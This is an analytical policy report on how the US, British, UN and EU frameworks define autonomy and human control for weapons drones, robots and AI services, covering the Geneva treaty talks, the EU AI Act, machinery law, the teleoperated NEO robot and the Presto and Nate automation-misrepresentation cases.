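The British Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined autonomy far more narrowly than the Pentagon's directive. It described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would perceive its surroundings, work out what its commander wanted and choose between several ways of achieving it, without depending on human oversight. The doctrine classed a machine as only "automated" if it responded to its sensors by following preset rules, with predictable results.

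Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition. Under the British definition it would be automated, because it follows a rule about radar signals and does not understand the purpose of the attack.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | Senior review, if American? | British doctrine (2017) |
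|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guided by hand over a wire | Outside the directive | No | Not autonomous |
| Remotely piloted aircraft firing at a truck that its crew chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Not autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, exempt | Automated |
| Drone that attacks any enemy radar it finds | Autonomous | Yes | Automated |
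| Future system that is told to keep a road open and works out how | Autonomous, if it selects targets | Yes | Autonomous |

Under this definition, Britain could truthfully promise never to build autonomous weapons and still buy a drone like the Harpy. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the ministry moved closer to the American approach by objecting to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without suitable human involvement.

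The British wording distinguishes a system that interprets a commander's purpose from one that looks for a radar signal. The Pentagon puts both in one category, although the first is much harder to predict. But a test based on understanding is almost impossible to apply, because people can argue indefinitely about whether software understands anything. Under the American test, an investigator can at least look for a record of who selected the target.

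### When software makes the target list

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon looks for autonomy in the wrong place. People tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, but in a large drone war the important decisions may come from software that combines reports from many sensors, assigns targets and tells each drone where to go. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention.

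Suppose such a program produces a list of 80 vehicles, an officer approves the whole list in two minutes, and 80 simple drones fly to the coordinates. Each drone attacks only a target that an operator selected, so each is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The directive may not cover the program either, because it applies only to weapons. But the officer spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each vehicle, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that anyone would catch a mistake at that speed.

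CSIS's proposal would cover a program that sends out the drones by itself, but it would not change the result for the officer with the list, because somebody did intervene. The paper also suggests that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which goes too far. Software that schedules fuel deliveries contributes to killing in some sense, and reviewers who had to cover it would have little time left for weapons. A more useful rule might set the minimum information and time a person must have before their approval counts as selecting a target.

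The 2023 glossary makes this harder because it changed the definition of target selection. In 2012, the Department of Defense defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which is a decision. The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which software routinely does. Read literally, the new definition means that the program selected the 80 vehicles and the officer merely agreed. The drafters can't have meant that, since the same glossary lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets for its operator. A revised directive could easily restore the word "determination".

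### An overdue rewrite

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appeared to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum gives few clues about what the update will contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed", which describes supervisory control. A weapon that selects its own targets could meet this standard if someone can watch it and call it off. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Just Security would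 prefer modest changes, mainly clearer limits on target groups and a decision about where AI systems that plan operations belong.

A yearly review is sensible when the technology is changing this fast. But it could make the directive less dependable for anyone who cites it in a contract or a treaty negotiation, because its key terms might mean something different a year later.

### The dispute with Anthropic

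In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether Claude could be used in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic wanted assurances against both uses, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to a November explanation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

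The directive doesn't define "fully autonomous weapons", and the phrase has at least three plausible meanings. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop, as opposed to weapons that a person supervises. A ban on weapons with full autonomy in that sense would not cover Patriot's automatic mode. If the phrase means every weapon that the directive calls autonomous, a ban would cover Patriot, because that category includes supervised weapons. Under the British definition of 2017, a ban might cover no existing weapon.

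Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February statement that he meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. He considered current AI models too unreliable for that. His definition is close to the Congressional Research Service's, but people could still dispute what it covers, because a language model is more likely to sort intelligence and suggest targets than to steer a missile. If Claude had compiled the list of 80 vehicles, the officer's two-minute approval would have kept a person in the loop.

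A promise to obey the law and Pentagon policy would not have given Anthropic what it asked for, since neither prohibits autonomous weapons. The company would have needed a clause restricting a specific function, such as one forbidding the use of Claude to choose a target unless an officer has examined that target individually. Both sides could then check the records for compliance, regardless of how they classified the weapon.

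The June memorandum has made such clauses harder to obtain. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly modify an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

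### A command for drones of every kind

The directive uses "autonomous" in a narrow sense, but the Pentagon is building an organisation that uses the word for almost anything without a crew. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of "autonomous and robotic assets" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

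The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. It needs legislation, and the Pentagon aims to have it working by 1 October 2027. A planning memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the approved mission, which is to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building and sustaining cheap "unmanned capabilities". The mission statement uses the two terms as if they meant the same thing. A drone that a soldier flies by hand through video goggles would belong to the command, although the directive may not apply to it.

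There are practical reasons to put all these machines under one commander. Hand-flown and self-guiding drones need many of the same factories, batteries, radio frequencies and repair crews, and a software update may turn one kind into the other. The broad name doesn't weaken the directive, since every combatant commander has to follow it.

Treating teleoperation and autonomy as the same thing makes public information less useful. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office that buys drones, started with $225 million and that about $54 billion was requested for it for 2027. The 2027 figure doesn't show how much would pay for weapons that select their own targets and how much for drones with human pilots. A voter might object to the whole sum because they oppose the former, or approve it all because they support the latter.

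The shared label could also affect training. The November memo gave planners until 4 December to instruct the services on new career fields for robotics. If the services put all drone jobs in one field, they could give the same training to pilots who fly by hand and to people who supervise self-guiding drones, even though the supervisors' work is closer to that of a Patriot crew.

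## Drones in Ukraine that carry on without a radio link, and the treaty talks in Geneva

A small attack drone in Ukraine can switch from teleoperation to autonomy in the last few seconds of its flight. A pilot steers it by radio most of the way, and when the link fails near the target, onboard software completes the attack. Whether such a drone should count as an autonomous weapon depends on what the software can do in those seconds. Diplomats in Geneva have agreed on a working definition that partly answers this question, but they have not agreed on what to do about the weapons that fit it.

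### Two answers to jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the radio frequencies that carry the drone's video and the pilot's commands. If the noise is strong enough, the pilot sees static or the drone stops responding. The link is usually weakest near the target, where the pilot needs to steer precisely, because the drone is far from its pilot, close to enemy jammers and flying so low that hills and buildings block the signal.

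Both armies have turned to drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and isn't affected by radio jamming. The pilot keeps a clear picture and control of the drone until impact, and can turn it away at any moment. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. The wire-guided missiles that the Pentagon's directive excludes work on the same principle.

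The other response is onboard guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it, with or without a radio link. Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that could pursue a selected target after losing its connection. Its operators flew it by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

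### How much onboard guidance helps

In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones flown with video goggles failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated, also in early 2025, that drones without onboard guidance succeeded 10% to 20% of the time, and that guidance raised the rate to about 70% or 80%. At Bondar's rates, a unit would need an average of five to ten drones per hit without onboard guidance, and one or two with it.

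If 60% to 80% of drones fail to arrive, then 20% to 40% do arrive, about twice Bondar's rate. Both estimates could be right, because a drone that arrives may still miss or fail to explode. Neither comes from a controlled trial, and units may use guided drones against different targets or where there is less jamming, so guidance may not explain the whole improvement. Jammers and software have also changed a lot since early 2025.

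A high hit rate shows that drones usually strike what their pilots aimed at, but not whether the targets were lawful or who was near them.

### Following a target and choosing a new one

Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the link fails, and the truck drives behind a barn. Depending on its software, the drone could fly on to where the truck was last visible, break off the attack, or look for another truck. It chooses a new target only in the last case.

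The drone could also switch targets by mistake. If a second truck came out from behind the barn, the software might follow it because the two trucks look alike. The drone would then attack a truck that no person selected, even though nobody designed it to choose targets.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. The drones mostly followed targets that people had chosen. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and each drone could adjust its path after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own camera, and detonate on impact. If an operator selected a row of parked bombers and the software selected one bomber from the row, the software made part of the choice. That is about as safe a choice as software could make, because parked bombers are easy to recognise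 and stay where they are.

Videos and satellite images of the damage leave no serious doubt that the Spiderweb attack happened. There is less evidence about who chose what, since that information comes mainly from Ukraine. Just Security doesn't say how many drones lost their signal or what those drones then did.

The Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, is the most likely example of a drone that chooses its own targets. It can work where jamming makes radio control impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, but this account comes from a country at war with Russia. Wreckage can reveal a drone's computer and camera, but it may not show whether someone loaded a picture of a particular target before launch. The evidence for the V2U's capabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has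 chosen its own target in any particular attack.

The evidence is weaker still for the Turkish-made Kargu-2 in Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Libyan government forces had used weapons of this type against supply convoys and retreating fighters, and that the weapons could attack without a data link to their operators. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator is meant to carry out the entire precision strike. The panel wrote that the fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. That sentence covers both remotely piloted and autonomous weapons and does not specify which attacked whom. The report supports the claim that the drone could attack without a data link, but it does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone autonomously.

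### Ten seconds without a pilot

A drone flying at 90 km/h covers 25 metres every second. If the pilot marks a truck and the link fails 250 metres from it, software controls the drone for the last ten seconds of the flight. In that time, a car at 50 km/h can travel nearly 140 metres and a person on foot about 14.

The pilot's oversight ends with the choice of target. Armies have long accepted gaps of this kind, since a gunner can't recall a shell that may take much longer than ten seconds to land. Unlike a shell, which continues towards the place where the gunner aimed it, a drone with onboard guidance steers towards an object, and it may head for the wrong one if its software misidentifies the target.

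Suppose the truck stops and a bus full of civilians pulls up beside it. A pilot with a fibre-optic cable could steer away, but one who has lost the link won't know the bus is there. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Because a pilot with a blank screen can't see either of these things, the legal protection for the people on the bus has to come earlier, from the pilot's choice of when and where to mark a target. A commander who knows that links usually fail 250 metres out can plan for those ten seconds. It may then be reasonable to mark a tank in an empty field, but not a van in a market street.

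Better jamming also gives pilots a reason to mark targets from further away. They then decide from a smaller, less detailed image, and the scene has more time to change before impact.

### The working definition in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under the treaty adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus. According to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the report's definition covers a combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. The definition excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out the attack decide on the specific target and timing.

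Shortly before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that what matters in the definition is "what a system is capable of doing", according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon's intended use can keep it in the semi-autonomous category.

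In den Bosch, the chair, read "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon reads its own similar term, so the exclusion does not apply if people name only a class of targets. Bangladesh had wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. A Spiderweb operator would have had to pick out each bomber under Bangladesh's wording, but only the row of bombers under the chair's reading.

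Ireland thought the exclusion for targets chosen by people was a loophole. It argued in the debate that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates (United Nations, 2026). Ireland, Panama and others supported a Brazilian proposal to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The adopted wording mentions timing, which appears to partly meet their concern. A numerical limit on the time between a person's last view of the target and the attack would be clearer, since an assessment is usually still sound after ten seconds but may be worthless after half an hour. But a single number would be hard to agree on, because an assessment of a bridge stays accurate for longer than an assessment of a truck, which can move.

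The states also argued about the word "lethal". An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that a weapon can fit the definition even when used only to damage objects. A drone that attacks an empty bomber could therefore still fit the definition.

| Drone | Does it fit the Geneva definition? |
|---|---|
| One that a pilot steers until impact, by radio or cable | No, because it can't attack without the pilot |
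| One that follows a marked target and can't select another | No, because a person chose the target and the timing |
| A Spiderweb drone, as Just Security describes it | Probably not, if an operator chose a particular group of aircraft |
| The V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Yes |
| The Kargu-2 | Yes, if it can find its own targets, unless people chose the target and timing of the attack |

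A drone with both abilities is the hardest to classify. Suppose its software can select targets, but in this attack a pilot has marked the truck. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests the drone fits the definition, while the exclusion suggests it doesn't. In practice, the weapon may need the safeguards for autonomous weapons when an army tests and buys it, even if a particular attack falls outside the definition. If the group wants that result, it should state this in its future text.

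### The Red Cross and meaningful human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways their users can't predict, and restricts all others. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it.

Neither ban would apply to a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked, as long as it does so reliably. A V2U that searches for vehicles to attack would face restrictions, and one that searches for soldiers to attack would be illegal. That distinction is justified because a soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, and software that can recognise a human figure may not detect either change. A ban on targeting people would not protect soldiers inside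 vehicles, but it would prevent some of the worst mistakes.

The expert group did not agree on what such bans should contain. 日本時事新聞 reports that, in the ICRC's view, the group mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law, and the final text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for it.

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the ICRC also used during the November conference in its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person understands what the weapon will do, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can limit or stop the attack. A pilot who marks a tank in an empty field has most of this control but cannot stop the attack once the link fails. A soldier who releases a drone to search a district for any military vehicle has much less control.

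The draft of December 2025 used a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It called for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. Turkey, where STM is based, joined the consensus in September but stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. That reading is reasonable, because such a requirement would rule out ordinary homing missiles.

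The draft also directed states to ensure that people could deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or that the weapon could destroy or deactivate itself. The adopted report calls for a way to stop or disable the weapon, but only as far as feasible. When a drone's link is jammed, the only safeguards left are those built into it, such as breaking off the attack when it loses sight of its target.

### Why the United States and Russia object

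The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about revision has some merit, because a treaty that described the drones of 2024 in detail might already be out of date. But a treaty could leave out technical detail and forbid a result, such as an attack on a person no human selected. The claim about civilians is plausible when guidance keeps a drone from veering into a house after its link fails. It is less convincing for a drone that searches for its own targets, because a drone that steers accurately can still choose the wrong target.

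Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In November it objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold supports a treaty, and the final bargaining took place in private. The conference's final document doesn't name the countries that objected or give their reasons, so it can't confirm his account.

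### What the November conference decided

Most countries supported moving to negotiations. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions, found 76 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 70 of them CCW members. At the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

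The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Several proposals were under consideration when its review conference opened on 16 November. One came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Panama and Mexico. Another, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees.

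| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

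The conference couldn't adopt its agenda, which Løvold says Russia had blocked on the first day. He says that in the last hours, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

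The experts must now write a document that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. They will also consider whether the law needs to be developed further. The conference did not decide whether the document will ban anything or be binding. The experts are to recommend its legal status, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

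They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and their chair will report on progress to the CCW's members that November. Their own report, with any recommendation, is due at the members' meeting in 2028. For a treaty to follow, the members would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, and each country would have to ratify it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a target of 2026 for a binding agreement, but In den Bosch had already said in March that states would realistically miss it, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

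Switzerland's foreign ministry called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement posted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The mandate is some progress, because it is to write a document, and the previous one was only to list elements of a possible document. But the United States and Russia can still block the report in 2028, and the wording they accepted commits them to very little.

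Because the CCW works by consensus, either government can block a protocol. A protocol binds only the countries that join it, so either could also agree to one in 2028 and never ratify it. Those who want strict rules are being asked to weaken them for governments that may not join anyway.

Løvold concludes that supporters should pursue a treaty elsewhere. The General Assembly decides by majority, or a group of willing countries could negotiate on their own, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Such a treaty could have clear prohibitions, but it would not bind Russia, whose army uses the V2U, unless Russia joined. It could also lose members if a powerful neighbour stayed out. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

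## AI rules, and robots or services partly run by people

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which exempts military systems, regulates AI systems according to their risk. A program needs only a little independence from people to count as an AI system, much less than a weapon needs to count as autonomous under the Geneva definition. Even so, a robot may fall outside the Act if a remote operator controls its every movement.

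### A low threshold for autonomy

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The Act's preamble describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explains that the definition therefore excludes systems designed to work only with full manual control.

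A program that recommends which job applicants to interview has enough autonomy, even if a manager makes every decision, because it works out the recommendations by itself. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon that only proposes targets to its operator is semi-autonomous.

Suppose a worker controls a pair of warehouse robot arms from another city by moving her hands, and fixed formulas written by engineers turn her movements into motor commands. The arms probably fall outside the Act, because they do nothing independently of her and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. If a software update later adds a trained model that works out where each finger should go when she reaches for a box, the robot contains an AI system and comes under the Act, even though she may hardly notice the difference.

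A two-legged robot is unlikely to be purely teleoperated. Its operator can direct the hands and choose where it walks, but onboard software has to keep it upright by making many small corrections a second, which nobody could do over a delayed link. If engineers trained that software instead of writing its rules, the robot contains an AI system even while a person directs all its work.

The Act imposes few duties unless a system is "high-risk", a category that includes software for hiring or border control and AI that keeps certain products safe. A model that helps a robot grip boxes probably isn't high-risk, but one that stops the arm when someone walks too close might be, depending on whether the product needs an outside body's approval.

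### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
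- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Human oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. When software identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Whoever uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

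Article 14 is much more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it sets no minimum decision time, no maximum delay and no limit on how many machines one person may oversee. Its requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because being aware of the bias doesn't help an operator who has no way to check the machine's findings.

A "safe state" is easy to define for some machines and hard for others. A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually cut its power and hold still. A humanoid that cuts its power on the stairs falls, so its stop button has to start a controlled movement, such as sitting down, and that movement needs working software.

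Article 14 fits a person who reviews a machine's output better than one who controls its movements. If the warehouse worker's grip software counted as high-risk, she would be overseeing the software that finishes her movements while operating the robot. The provider would have to show that she could tell when the software had changed her command and could cancel the change before the robot's fingers closed.

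The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act do not bind anyone yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI that manufacturers build into regulated products. Other parts of the Act are going ahead, including two new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

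The amendments also clarify how the Act interacts with sector-specific laws, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. This may matter as much for robots as the delay does, because machinery law has its own rules on remote control and supervision, and manufacturers need to know which rules apply.

### Operators and supervisors in machinery law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. According to CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery, it applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period. The 2006 directive it replaces assumed that every mobile machine had a driver, who might ride on it, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. The directive had no requirements for driverless machines.

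The new regulation keeps the role of remote driver and adds the role of supervisor for machines that run themselves. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, says mobile machinery must let a supervisor receive information about it remotely. The supervisor may also stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, but may not control it remotely to do its work.

| Arrangement | What the distant person does | Specific safeguards |
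|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Drives the machine and works its tools | The machine stops if it loses the control signal, and signals its movements or otherwise protects people it could hit or crush |
| Autonomous mode | Nothing, most of the time | The manufacturer specifies where the machine may travel and work, and where it is dangerous to stand |
| Supervision of autonomous mode | Receives alerts; stops, restarts or parks the machine | The supervisor can see the working area, directly or on a screen; the machine can't run if the supervision function is off |

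The regulation separates supervising from operating by limiting the commands a supervisor can give. An inspector can check that limit by looking at the controls, which is easier than checking the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving.

Many other requirements apply in every mode. A wireless connection must not create a hazard when it drops, fluctuates or returns. For example, if a robot loses its connection and stops while lowering a crate, and someone reaches underneath to help, the robot must not drop the crate or finish lowering it when the connection returns. Only one control position may be active at a time, but every stop button must keep working. Machines whose software learns must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

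Manufacturers must also keep records. A machine must log interventions and versions of its safety software for five years, and data on decisions by software-based safety systems for one year. Authorities can demand these records to check compliance, but the regulation reserves them for that purpose, so an injured person may not be able to get them.

The regulation leaves road vehicles, ships, aircraft and weapons to other laws. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. That exclusion made sense for toasters and washing machines, but it could now cover a walking robot.

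### A remote worker in the living room

In October 2025, 1X, a company founded in Norway, began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for housework. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that month, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For complicated chores such as vacuuming, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot and sees through its cameras.

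The company calls this "Expert Mode" and has disclosed it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first. The owner uses an app to choose when an operator may take control and what the operator should do. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the owner can close off parts of the home. NEO isn't meant to lift anything very heavy, hot or sharp, which rules out some of the worst accidents whether or not an operator is in control.

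In these teleoperation sessions, the operator folds the laundry, and the recording helps 1X train NEO to fold laundry by itself. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a more capable robot. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered NEO to agree to let operators see into their home. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, however, quotes an assurance that owners can "always opt out" of helping to improve NEO. Both can be true if opting out keeps the recordings out of training but still lets operators do chores. If an owner refused operators as well, the robot could do very little, judging by the Journal's test.

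1X says it can blur people so that operators can't see them. This hides faces and bodies but not the letters on the table or the pills by the bed. It may also make NEO less safe. An operator who can't clearly see a crawling baby can't reliably steer the robot around her, so NEO would have to detect the baby by itself. Hiding more from operators therefore requires more autonomy from the robot. Under the EU's machinery rules, an operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in a danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there, or it must give a warning and leave people time to get away. The last option wouldn't protect a baby, who can't respond to a warning.

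### Which rules follow the robot home

If a court treated NEO as a household appliance, the machinery regulation wouldn't apply to it. The same robot cleaning rooms in a hotel would have to meet every requirement in the table. That would be odd, because toddlers, unlike hotel staff, can't be trained to keep clear of a robot. General EU product-safety law would still require NEO to be safe, but it has no detailed rules for remote operators. The EU could close the gap by stating that the exclusion doesn't cover machines that move around by themselves or under remote control.

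Whether a robot is autonomous or teleoperated also affects compensation. New EU rules make manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defective products sold after 9 December 2026, and they count software as a product. If NEO's grip software fails and the robot drops a dish on a guest's foot, the guest has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. If a careless operator drops the dish, the guest probably has to prove negligence. The new rules also cover digital services that a product needs in order to work, but it isn't clear whether a remote operator counts as one. In either case, the guest first has to find out whether software or an operator was controlling the robot.

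Privacy law applies in both modes, but teleoperation adds a remote operator who can watch. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts people who handle data for purely household purposes, so the owner may be exempt, but 1X isn't. The company would need a legal basis for each use of the video. An operator has to see the laundry to fold it, but keeping the recording to train a model is a separate purpose. If the company relied on consent for training but made NEO unusable without it, it would have trouble showing that the consent was freely given. Guests, children and cleaners haven't agreed to any use of the video, and they can't look up the owner's settings. If the operator is outside the EU, the company must also meet the GDPR's conditions for sending personal data abroad.

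In the United States, protection depends largely on state law and on what the company has promised, because federal regulators can pursue companies that deceive their customers.

Labour law depends more than the other rules on whether a robot is teleoperated or autonomous, because it applies only when there is a worker. An operator is entitled to rest breaks and a minimum wage, but software doing the same chore through the same robot is not. The operator's rights generally come from the country where she works, not the country where the robot is. The Robot Report suggests that 1X offer NEO as a platform for remote maids in homes, hotels and care facilities. A maid in Manila could then clean a flat in Berlin for Philippine wages and without the protection of German working-hours law. She might earn more than she could locally, but her employer would have a reason not to hire in Berlin. German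 inspectors also couldn't check how long she had been working, even though a tired operator could injure someone in the flat.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt new protections for people who find work through online platforms. These could help operators who work in Europe, but not a maid who operates a robot from Manila.

### Human work sold as AI

1X tells its customers about its remote operators. In two American cases, companies allegedly sold people's work as the work of software.

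Presto Automation made Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In filings from October 2022 to May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the company's own version worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The original version needed a worker for every order. An improved version, which Presto tested from June 2023, still needed one for about 70% of orders.

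Presto's rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. A restaurant manager might reasonably care about that figure because it shows how often an employee has to leave the grill. But an investor who reads "non-intervention" will assume that extra orders cost almost nothing to process, although each one needed a paid worker. Presto later disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% even by the company's definition. In January 2023, one executive had warned colleagues that the company was telling investors about its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

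Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. They say that in late 2021 Saniger also had engineers build simple bots to handle some of the purchases.

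| | Presto Voice | Nate |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed automation | More than 95% of orders without intervention | Full automation, apart from unusual cases |
| Actual automation | None in the original version, about 30% in the 2023 test, according to the SEC | Effectively zero, according to prosecutors |
| Legal action | SEC order of January 2025 for misleading investors | Criminal charges of securities and wire fraud in April 2025, and an SEC lawsuit |
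| Status | Settled; Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine | Allegations only; Saniger is presumed innocent |

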